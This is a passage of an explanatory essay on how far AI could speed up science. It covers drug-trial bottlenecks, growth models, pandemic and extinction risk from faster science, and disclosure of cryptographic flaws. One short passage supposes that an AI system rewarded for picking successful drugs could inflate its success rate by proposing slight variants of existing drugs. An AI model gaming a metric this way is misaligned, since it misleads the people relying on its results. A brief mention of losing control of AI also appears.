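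Reuse and simulation depend on earlier work in the physical world. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that took 100,000 PhD-years to produce, by Duraisamy's guess in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. AI models now forecast the weather well, but they build on more than 50 years of sensor data and physical simulation. A simulation can replace an experiment only when scientists already know the rules that govern the system. They know the rules for airflow over a wing, even if the calculation takes a lot of computing power, but they mostly don't know the rules for a new drug in a human body and need experiments to find them. Careful design could plausibly cut the number of experiments several-fold in many fields, but nobody has shown that it could cut the number a thousandfold.

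Laboratories can also move money and people to whatever is scarce. Researchers in the Google survey already reported growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that as hypotheses become easier to generate, governments should pay for instruments and shared facilities instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct people in running many more experiments at once, until robots can take over.

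Jones's ceilings already include some of this, because the laboratories in his model put their savings into the remaining tasks. Robots would go further by taking over human tasks, the change that raises the ceilings most. Automated laboratories already do this, but only for repetitive work.

Epoch AI could find only one public analysis of the kind it recommends, and that analysis supports this reply. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour, and found that its capacity could double within weeks. This suggests that a shortage of equipment might not last long. But Binder's robots build something that engineers already know how to make, so the result doesn't show how long robots would take to discover something new. Extra laboratories let researchers test a thousand materials at once, but if each test takes a month and each new design depends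 on the previous results, ten rounds still take ten months.

### Mathematics and particle physics

Mathematics comes closest to being limited by thought alone. In late 2025 Duraisamy guessed that thinking and routine work made up about 90% of what slows mathematicians down, which by Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speed-up. The same reasoning gave a limit of about 1.4 times for commercial aviation, which needs prototypes, test flights and safety certificates.

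The guess of 90% now looks too low for proving theorems, because AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks, with no slow physical step. People are still the bottleneck if the aim is for mathematicians to understand the results, as the Riemann proof shows. The share of tasks that AI can do, and so the limit on the speed-up, depends on whether the aim is checked proofs or human understanding.

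According to Amodei, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and it is unclear whether superintelligent physicists would do much better. Computers have already transformed important parts of the field, but the economist Bronwyn Hall points out, in comments that Jones cites, that people still do a large share of the important tasks. One reason may be that new tools create new work.

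AI could search existing collision data for signals that people have missed, and help design a larger accelerator and plan its construction. Engineers would still have to dig the tunnel, make and install the magnets, and run the machine long enough to record rare events. Until then, theorists could calculate the predictions of every rival theory for a few dollars each, but they would have no new collisions to test them against.

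## How soon do discoveries become treatments, products and economic growth?

A new drug usually takes well over a decade to reach patients, and most of that time is spent on trials in people, which AI has barely shortened so far. For the wider economy, one prominent model gives results ranging from a small rise in growth over fifty years to explosive growth around 2060. The outcome depends on how quickly machines improve and take over the tasks people still do.

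### The path of a drug

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI first exists. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", in a passage quoted in Manton's *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, the gains would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei is also open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in the same period (quoted in Lockwood, *From Machines of Loving Grace*).

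Developing a drug starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to the disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule in cells and animals. Trials in people come in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

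The table shows how long each stage takes and how many drugs get through it. The time for discovery comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, and the other times, for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

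| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | – | Yes, to 12–18 months at one company |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | No clear sign |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | No clear sign |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | No clear sign |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 92% | No clear sign |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs enter trials for each one that regulators approve. The trials and review take 10.5 years in total. Even if a powerful AI system designed a perfect drug on its first day, most patients would still wait that long for it under today's procedures. Amodei's forecast therefore implies much faster trials, unless "progress" includes treatments that are not yet available. Existing drugs with a new use, such as ripasudil, can move faster because doctors already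 know how people tolerate them.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In September 2026, the first patient received a dose in what Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI.

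The company's software ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, networks of interacting proteins, scientific papers and patents, and put a little-studied protein, TNIK, at the top of one category. A second program proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. The company estimates that this stage normally takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

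Insilico Medicine's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July 2026 that in the later stages of drug development "you're moving with the speed of traffic." *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the company's Phase III trial as surprisingly traditional. About 50 hospitals and clinics will enrol 320 patients, who will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks without knowing which.

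The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. The last four years of that plan break down as follows:

- 26 months to enrol the patients
- 12 months to treat the last of them
- 1 month to get initial results
- 3 months to prepare the application
- 6 months for the regulator to decide.

Had the software found the target and the molecule instantly, approval would come only about 18 months sooner.

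Rentosertib may also fail. Insilico Medicine reports that in a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients. But only 18 people took that dose and 17 took the placebo, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. At the success rates in the table, a drug that starts Phase III has roughly an even chance of approval.

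### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

If discovery takes four years, the middle of the usual range, a successful drug takes 14.5 years in total. Instant discovery would cut this to 10.5 years, a saving of 28%. These figures leave out the animal safety tests between discovery and Phase I, and including them would make the percentage saving smaller.

Shortening the delay also produces only a one-time gain. If every drug arrived four years sooner, patients would benefit earlier, but afterwards the number of new drugs per year would be the same as before. A lasting increase in that number requires more candidates in trials or a higher success rate.

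The success rate determines how much trial time each new drug takes up, including the time spent on failures:

years of trials per approved drug = (2.3 + 3.6·p₁ + 3.3·p₁p₂ + 1.3·p₁p₂p₃) / (p₁p₂p₃p₄)

p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of passing each phase, and p₄ is the chance of approval after passing all three. The numerator is the average time a candidate spends in trials and review. Dividing by the overall success rate accounts for the candidates that fail. The calculation assumes that a failing drug spends as long in each phase as a successful one.

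| Scenario | Years from target to approval | Candidates tested per approval | Years of trials per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 14.5 | 15 | 68 |
| Discovery takes no time | 10.5 | 15 | 68 |
| Phase II success doubles to 56% | 14.5 | 7.5 | 38 |
| 80% pass each phase | 14.5 | 2.1 | 17 |

With the same trial capacity, doubling Phase II success would produce about 1.8 times as many new drugs, and an 80% pass rate in every phase would produce four times as many. Neither change would get a particular drug to patients any sooner. If each candidate needs its own four-year discovery project, the total per approval would be 128 years, and either instant discovery or doubled Phase II success would cut it to 68. This comparison overstates the benefit of instant discovery, because a laboratory can work on its next candidate while an earlier one is in trials, and large trials are much more expensive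 than laboratory work.

Development costs set a similar limit. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of these costs to drugs that fail, so predicting every failure in advance would cut the cost of a new drug by at most 75%. The same review reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Great advances in laboratory tools were evidently not enough to prevent this decline, though it might have been steeper without them.

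Some evidence suggests that AI raises success rates. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the 47% in the table. But the difference may reflect which companies use AI and which diseases they choose. The rate for the whole industry was also over 75% in 2006–08, before AI could have had much effect. Phase I mainly tests safety, whereas most drugs fail in Phase II, often because they don't work. If Phase I success rose to 75% and later success rates stayed the same, 10.6% of candidates would reach the market instead of 6.7%. The gain would be smaller if the extra drugs that passed were mediocre, because more would fail later.

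A higher success rate isn't always better. Norstella attributes part of the long decline in success rates to companies trying new targets and harder diseases. If companies rewarded an AI system for picking drugs that succeed, it could raise the rate by proposing slight variations on drugs that already work.

### Why trials are slow

Some of the delay is biological. Lung scarring builds up over months, so researchers need time to see whether a drug slows it. AI can shorten this wait only if it finds an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts the later outcome. Finding and confirming such a sign requires long-term data from patients.

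Other delays are statistical. Patients vary, so a trial needs enough of them to tell the drug's effect from chance. A standard rule for comparing two groups is

patients per group ≈ 16·s²/d²

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary, and d is the difference that the drug makes. This number gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold for significance. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. At the enrolment rate planned for rentosertib, about 12 patients a month, a trial with 80 patients instead of 320 would fill in six or seven months instead of 26.

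Probably the best argument for expecting AI to speed up trials is that if it designed much more effective drugs, researchers would need far fewer patients to show that the drugs work. But small trials miss rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand, a trial must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Regulatory review takes 1.3 years on average, and regulators also set many of the rules for clinical trials. They can shorten the process. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on early signs of benefit, finish clinical development about three years sooner. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* estimates that a combined Phase II and III trial can take 37 months instead of the usual 6.7 years. That change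 alone would shorten the path from Phase I to approval from 10.5 years to just under 7, a larger saving than today's AI has achieved in drug discovery.

Companies also lose time between trials while they analyse results, raise money and sign up hospitals. These gaps recently grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that the whole clinical process took a median of 10 years in 2025, as long as at any point in the past decade. The slow stages were therefore not getting faster on their own, but most drugs now finishing trials entered them before today's AI existed, so these figures don't measure the effect AI will eventually have.

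### Weak links in the economy

Science produces more than treatments, and most other products don't need clinical trials. But bottlenecks also limit how much the economy grows when some tasks become very cheap. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends Benjamin Jones's reasoning about research to the whole economy. This Jones is Charles Jones, whose work underlies the idea production function.

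In their model, output depends on many tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. The tasks combine through the same kind of average as in Benjamin Jones's model, with the same bottleneck parameter θ. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/θ)

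Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With θ = −1, infinite productivity in software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of about −2.3, which means even stronger bottlenecks and a gain of just under 1%. They also consider AI becoming infinitely good at all cognitive work that people could do remotely, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output would then rise by just under a fifth with θ = −2.3, rise by half with θ = −1, and more than triple with θ = −⅓.

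These results assume that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. In the cognitive-work example, AI replaces half of all labour. If those workers moved to the tasks that still needed people and doubled the output of those tasks, the same formula with θ = −2.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Doubling is a generous assumption, because many accountants would lack the skills to work as electricians, but the example shows that the gain depends heavily on where displaced workers go. The calculation also leaves out new inventions, which AI would help to produce.

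In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the richer economy spends more on research, which produces more ideas. The simulations assume strong "fishing out" (φ = −2), meaning that new ideas become much harder to find as discoveries accumulate. The main unknown is how much faster machines improve than people.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved an average of 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If AI continues this pattern, economic growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than with constant growth.

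In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That date shouldn't be taken literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. The more useful result is that incomes take about 40 years to become infinite even after machines everywhere start improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

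The two futures are less different in kind than they look. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number, Φ. When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there, and Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Above 1, growth explodes. The first simulation has Φ = 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19%. It would just take a very long time. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would instead fall back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. For the next 75 years, however, the two paths would look the same.

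The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The simulated dates depend on this measurement, but the general result that a few slow tasks can hold back a largely automated economy does not.

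### Is the model out of date?

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. An economist could have written most of the model ten years ago, and it relies on decades of data from before the recent advances in AI.

Coey's most important objection is that companies will aim their inventions at the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines together, but if nursing became the main limit on the economy, anyone who automated it could make a fortune. This should speed up growth, but some bottlenecks are hard to remove even when companies try. Drug companies have had strong reasons to shorten trials for decades, yet trials have become longer.

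The model also treats better AI like any other idea, so it can't represent a software feedback loop that moves faster than the rest of the economy. Coey suggests adding digital workers, because investment in AI could increase their number much faster than the human population grows. This would matter greatly for programming, where AI systems already work somewhat like employees. It would matter less for manual tasks, unless robots also improved.

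Another objection is that AI might change the constants in the idea production function. It might raise φ by helping scientists combine earlier work, or raise λ by helping them waste less effort. Small changes could have large long-run effects because Φ is so close to 1. If everything else stayed the same, raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would raise Φ in the first simulation from 0.95 to about 1.02, enough for growth to explode eventually. But the explosion would still build up slowly, because Φ would be barely above 1.

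Coey also doubts that machines and people are simply substitutes within each task. A nurse with a good AI assistant may care for more patients, so AI could speed up bottleneck tasks without taking them over. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at only 0.5% a year on such tasks, a figure they chose by introspection. Coey offers no alternative forecast and admits that it is far easier to suggest such extensions than to model them. These objections are good reasons to expect faster growth than 2.5% by 2075, but they don't establish how much faster.

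### Research or ordinary work?

Even if AI greatly speeds up growth, research may not be the main cause. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by automating R&D. They accept that a technology used only to automate all R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but think it would be worth more elsewhere.

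Their main evidence comes from growth statistics. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. They estimate that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from capital, such as more machines and buildings per worker, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so there is far more work to automate outside R&D.

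They also expect research to be among the last jobs that AI can do completely. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in an official description of medical scientists' work need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too.

Growth statistics probably understate research's contribution to growth, because companies buy more machines partly as a result of research that has produced better ones. In the standard growth model, if labour receives 60% of income, each extra 1% of productivity from new technology eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7%, because companies invest in response. On that basis, R&D accounts for about a third of the growth in output per hour rather than a fifth. Ordinary automation also depends on earlier research. For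 example, someone had to invent the combine harvester before farmers could stop threshing by hand.

GDP is a poor measure of what a cure is worth. Suppose a drug costs $50,000 and gives a patient five more healthy years. If the patient values each of those years at $100,000, the benefit is worth ten times the price. When the patent expires and the price drops to $500, the drug adds less to GDP, although patients benefit just as much. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that most of the value of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it. They see this as a reason for companies to use AI outside R&D, which is plausible. But it also means that the most profitable uses of AI may not be the most beneficial ones.

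The 2026 proofs are evidence against the idea that AI will automate ordinary work before research, at least in mathematics, where AI systems solved famous problems while people still did most routine jobs. The idea fits medicine better. The software used to develop rentosertib finished its part in 18 months, but the drug now needs staff at about 50 sites to recruit patients, measure their breathing and watch for side effects. Automating that ordinary work might help patients more than speeding up discovery further.

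### How quickly organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will determine how quickly. They criticise technologists who assume that superintelligence will remove bottlenecks, and sceptics who point to a bottleneck without asking how it could be eased. For example, they accept that clinical trials would delay an AI-designed cure, but ask which parts of testing could be faster, whether computer simulations could replace some of it, and how regulators would need to change.

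Organisations sometimes have good reasons to adopt new technology slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool the company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay finds that where mistakes can be dangerous, organisations start using AI decades after it is invented, and many still rely on simple statistical models.

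That lag partly reflects the faults of earlier tools, so it may shrink as AI gets more reliable. Organisations can also move quickly when mistakes are easy to undo, as software companies did with coding agents. Even there, software releases rose far less than coding activity, which suggests that other parts of the work had not sped up as much. New companies could avoid some of these delays by organising around AI from the start, but a new drug company would still have to persuade existing hospitals to take part in its trials.

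## Is faster science good if it also speeds up dangerous technology?

Judging by the past, the benefits of faster science far outweigh the harms, even counting the deaths that forecasters expect from engineered pandemics. The answer is much less certain if faster science could also help end civilisation, because it then depends on how likely that is, how much the future is worth, and whether people can develop defences before they need them.

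### What a year of research is worth

Between 1970 and 2019, global life expectancy rose from 56 to 73 years, and average income almost tripled after inflation. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) credits science with about 56% of the recent rise in life expectancy and a quarter of the income growth that comes from technology. Both estimates involve some guesswork. They imply that a year of science eventually adds about ten weeks to the average life and 0.25% to everyone's income.

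If science lost a year and never made it up, people born later would lose an average of about ten weeks of life each. About 130 million people are born each year, so each later year's births would lose about 25 million years of life in total. The loss would be very uneven. Most people would hardly notice, but some would die decades early because a treatment arrived a year too late for them.

The benefits of higher income are harder to picture. In the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy tests the model's estimate that 40 years of progress should make a life 20% to 30% better against his own experience. His examples include remote work, online shopping and audiobooks, which together free up weeks each year, and friends who would have died without newer medicine. This is one person's introspection, but it suggests that the estimate isn't absurd.

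### Engineered pandemics

Clancy mainly worries that advances in biology will let small groups make viruses deadlier than any in nature. In the model, a "time of perils" begins once this becomes possible, and each year everyone then has an extra chance, d, of dying from such a virus. Faster science makes both the benefits and the time of perils arrive sooner.

Clancy first works through a simple version. A parent can delay science by a year, and the time of perils will begin when their child is born. Without the delay, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born either, so the expected loss is 2dU, where U is the value of one whole life. The grandchild also benefits from the extra science, through higher income (a proportional gain of x) and a longer life (y). The gain and the loss are equal when

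d = (x + y)/2

Clancy assumes that a year of healthy life is worth 2 units and that income adds to wellbeing in proportion to its logarithm. A 0.25% rise in income then adds 0.0025 units, so x is 0.125%. The longer life makes y about 0.261%. The break-even risk is therefore about 0.2% a year, and the parent should delay science only if the risk is higher.

The full model covers the whole world and uses more realistic timing. New science takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a virus could spread everywhere within months. Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI or war, that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. As a result, benefits 74 years away get less than a quarter of their full weight. In the version Clancy prefers, the break-even risk is 0.13%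 a year, roughly the same as repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every year.

To estimate the actual risk, Clancy uses a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated long-run dangers. The table gives the results. The return is the good done by a dollar spent on science, divided by the good done by giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
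|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Extra yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the future above which faster science is a net loss | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The return would be 69 without a time of perils. Even under the experts' forecast, it falls by less than a third, and the risk of death would have to be more than three times as high for faster science to be a net loss. The case for faster science is therefore strong if the danger is limited to deaths that civilisation can recover from.

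Automated research could change these figures in either direction. Under Clancy's assumptions, halving the 74-year delay would roughly double the weight of the benefits. But AI could help more people make dangerous viruses. The forecasters gave their estimates before today's systems existed.

### When extinction is possible

The last row of the table measures the future beyond the current era in years of the present world's total wellbeing. Clancy's results imply that a year of science is worth only about 0.02 to 0.03 of those years, or 8 to 11 days, because its benefits are small for each person and arrive late. Faster science is then a net loss if

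(extra yearly risk of extinction) × (value of the future) > 0.02 to 0.03

The experts' estimates imply that anyone who expects humanity to flourish for much more than another century should oppose faster science. Under the superforecasters' estimates, opposing it would make sense only for someone who values the future as much as about 19,000 years of the present.

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also rated a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, more than ten times as likely as those least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. These are fair reasons to lower the experts' estimate of extinction risk, but they hardly justify dividing it by more than 100. The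 experts' estimate is also uncertain, since only 14 biosecurity specialists took part.

Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that slowing science would come too late, because the dangerous knowledge is already published and AI will help people use it. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk by producing defences sooner. Multiplying these two chances by the chance that the experts are right gives a probability of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

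Even a 6% probability could be enough to make faster science harmful overall. If the experts' extinction risk applies in those cases, and faster science doesn't affect extinction risk in the others, the average extra risk is about 0.0014% a year. Faster science would then be a net loss for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of the present. Clancy acknowledges that the bad cases could outweigh the benefits, but is reluctant to rely on a model so far from historical experience. That caution is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether faster science is good overall.

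### Bringing the future forward

Clancy's model covers the effects of science until the world changes too much to predict. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks how humanity's entire future would change if all kinds of progress, including moral and political progress, came a year earlier.

Suppose humanity has 100 years left, and the quality of life is 1 this year, 2 next year and so on up to 100. Advancing progress by one year skips the year at 1. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people get a final year at 101 instead, a net gain of 100. If a future invention causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose the year at 1 and gain nothing.

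Ord's conclusion therefore depends on whether progress brings the end forward, which we can't learn from histories of rising living standards. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. In this example, though, uncertainty favours speed, because the expected gain is positive even if the probability of a fixed end is only about 1%. The case for caution is much stronger if faster progress also makes an avoidable catastrophe more likely, since we could then lose the entire future.

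Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speed can make such a catastrophe *less* likely. Suppose that each level of technology, A, carries a yearly risk of catastrophe, δ(A), however fast people reached it. The total risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Doubling the speed of progress, dA/dt, halves the time people spend at each level. If a dangerous period lasts 20 years with a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving it is about 82%. Getting through it in ten years raises that to 90%.

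Faster science improves humanity's chance of survival only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to be, because richer societies have more to lose and can give up consumption more easily. Governments should therefore spend more on safety as incomes rise, so that risk first increases and then falls. In their illustrative simulation, skipping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

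They reach a different conclusion from Clancy's main model because they assume that progress itself ends the danger. In Clancy's model, the time of perils ends only when something outside ordinary science transforms the world, so starting that period sooner makes it longer. Clancy agrees that faster science would look much better if it also ended the danger sooner.

The source of the risk also matters. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so it helps to reach effective safeguards quickly. A risky experiment is dangerous when somebody does it. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk if each is equally risky at any pace, but increases it if haste causes mistakes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to losing control of AI. Slowing down means living with today's risky models for longer, so it helps only if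 researchers use the extra time to make later models safer.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that wealth may not buy safety if governments fail to cooperate. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an early version of the model, in which consumption caused the risk. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, he argues that new technology is a more plausible cause of the worst dangers, and that extra spending may not be enough to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version lets technology raise the risk directly, but still relies on good policy to bring the risk down.

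A further objection, raised in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, is that stopping may be better if the risk is low now and a dangerous peak lies ahead. If the present risk were 0.01% a year, it would take more than 2,000 years to add up to the risk from a peak with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason to avoid permanent stagnation, but it doesn't establish that a century of progress in a decade would be safe.

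### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for higher incomes. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In one example, growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year for as long as people keep using the AI. They should stop when the expected loss from another year equals the gain:

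δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c)

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and c is consumption relative to today's. u(c) is the value of a year of life, and u′(c) is the rate at which that value rises with consumption.

Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the rule is to stop when 6 + ln c = 10. That happens after 40 years, with consumption about 55 times as high and a 33% chance that everyone has died. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones as surprised that people with these preferences would accept such a gamble.

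The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The faster it does, the less reason people who are already comfortable have to risk their lives for more. If economists' usual measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, the same rule means stopping after four and a half years. Consumption would then be 57% higher, and the chance of extinction would be just over 4%.

People may accept more risk from AI if it could also help them live longer. According to the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, even fairly cautious people might accept a double-digit chance of extinction if AI doubled their lifespans. The calculation assumes that people can stop using dangerous AI and then be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main objection is that stopping doesn't remove dangers that already exist.

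### When decisions don't speed up

Even a society that wanted to manage these risks well might not have time, because AI could speed up technology far more than it speeds up elections, treaty negotiations or people's ability to change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this problem asymmetric acceleration. This problem would not arise if every part of history ran ten times as fast, because the same events would happen, only sooner.

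MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century's events compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier. A tenfold speed-up is also like technology advancing at its historical pace while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

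MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options, which might make some decisions both faster and better. The argument depends on how much of good decision-making still needs human time. Even if advice arrives in seconds, rival governments may need months to build trust or agree on how to inspect each other's laboratories.

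Harm may also arrive sooner than benefits. A new drug has to pass every stage of testing before it helps patients, while an attacker may need to find only one weakness. Charles Jones (2026) argues similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links" in the economy delay the gains from AI, but damaging a single link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

### Developing protection first

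Technologies need not all advance at the same speed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. Ord points out that if faster progress is bad overall but good in some fields, it must be even worse in the others, which might be a reason to slow them down.

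The classic objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research will protect people. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann expected secrecy to work for perhaps five years and any division between useful and harmful technology to break down within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close.

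The objection is strongest for basic research, where a discovery about how viruses enter cells could help both vaccine designers and attackers. It is much weaker for some practical tools, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which helps catch natural and engineered outbreaks early and offers an attacker very little. Funders can therefore support some protective work without first sorting all of biology into safe and dangerous research.

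There is also good reason to start protective work early. Researchers can change direction quickly, as they did after Covid-19 appeared, when about 5% of new scientific papers were about the disease. But the mRNA vaccines built on decades of earlier work, and effective treatment for AIDS took years to develop even after funding surged. Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies. This is sensible where protective work can proceed independently, but it doesn't help much when the same discovery is useful to both attackers and defenders.

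### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptographers face this problem constantly, because they have to look for attacks to find out whether a design is safe. That search protects people from relying on a weak design, but a funder sorting projects beforehand would probably call it dangerous and call the new design protective.

Defenders gain time if researchers find a flaw in a design before anyone deploys it, because its developers can still repair or withdraw it. If researchers find the flaw a few years later, companies might have to replace the design in millions of devices while attackers exploit the flaw.

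The gain is less certain for cryptography already in use, because replacing it can take much longer than finding a flaw in it. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment may need years to switch. If the flaw affects encryption, switching also won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

Whether defenders gain time then depends on when an attacker would have found the flaw. Suppose the switch takes three years. If an attacker would have secretly found the flaw in two, a warning now leaves defenders exposed for only one year. Without it, they might not start switching until after the first attacks. If nobody else would have found the flaw for ten years, a public warning could do harm by giving attackers a reason to look for it before the switch is finished. The first case becomes more likely as AI makes such searches easier, because attackers can use similar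 systems.

Researchers can lower the risk of a warning by telling only the organisations that have to make the switch. If secrecy lasts about five years, as von Neumann guessed, that would be long enough in this example. But a secret may not last that long if thousands of organisations must act on it.

Pausing the search for flaws would help defenders only if it delayed attackers more than it delayed efforts to find and fix other weaknesses. A pause by a few laboratories is unlikely to do that if attackers elsewhere can keep using similar tools.

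## Why does the benefit depend on whether AI systems are aligned?

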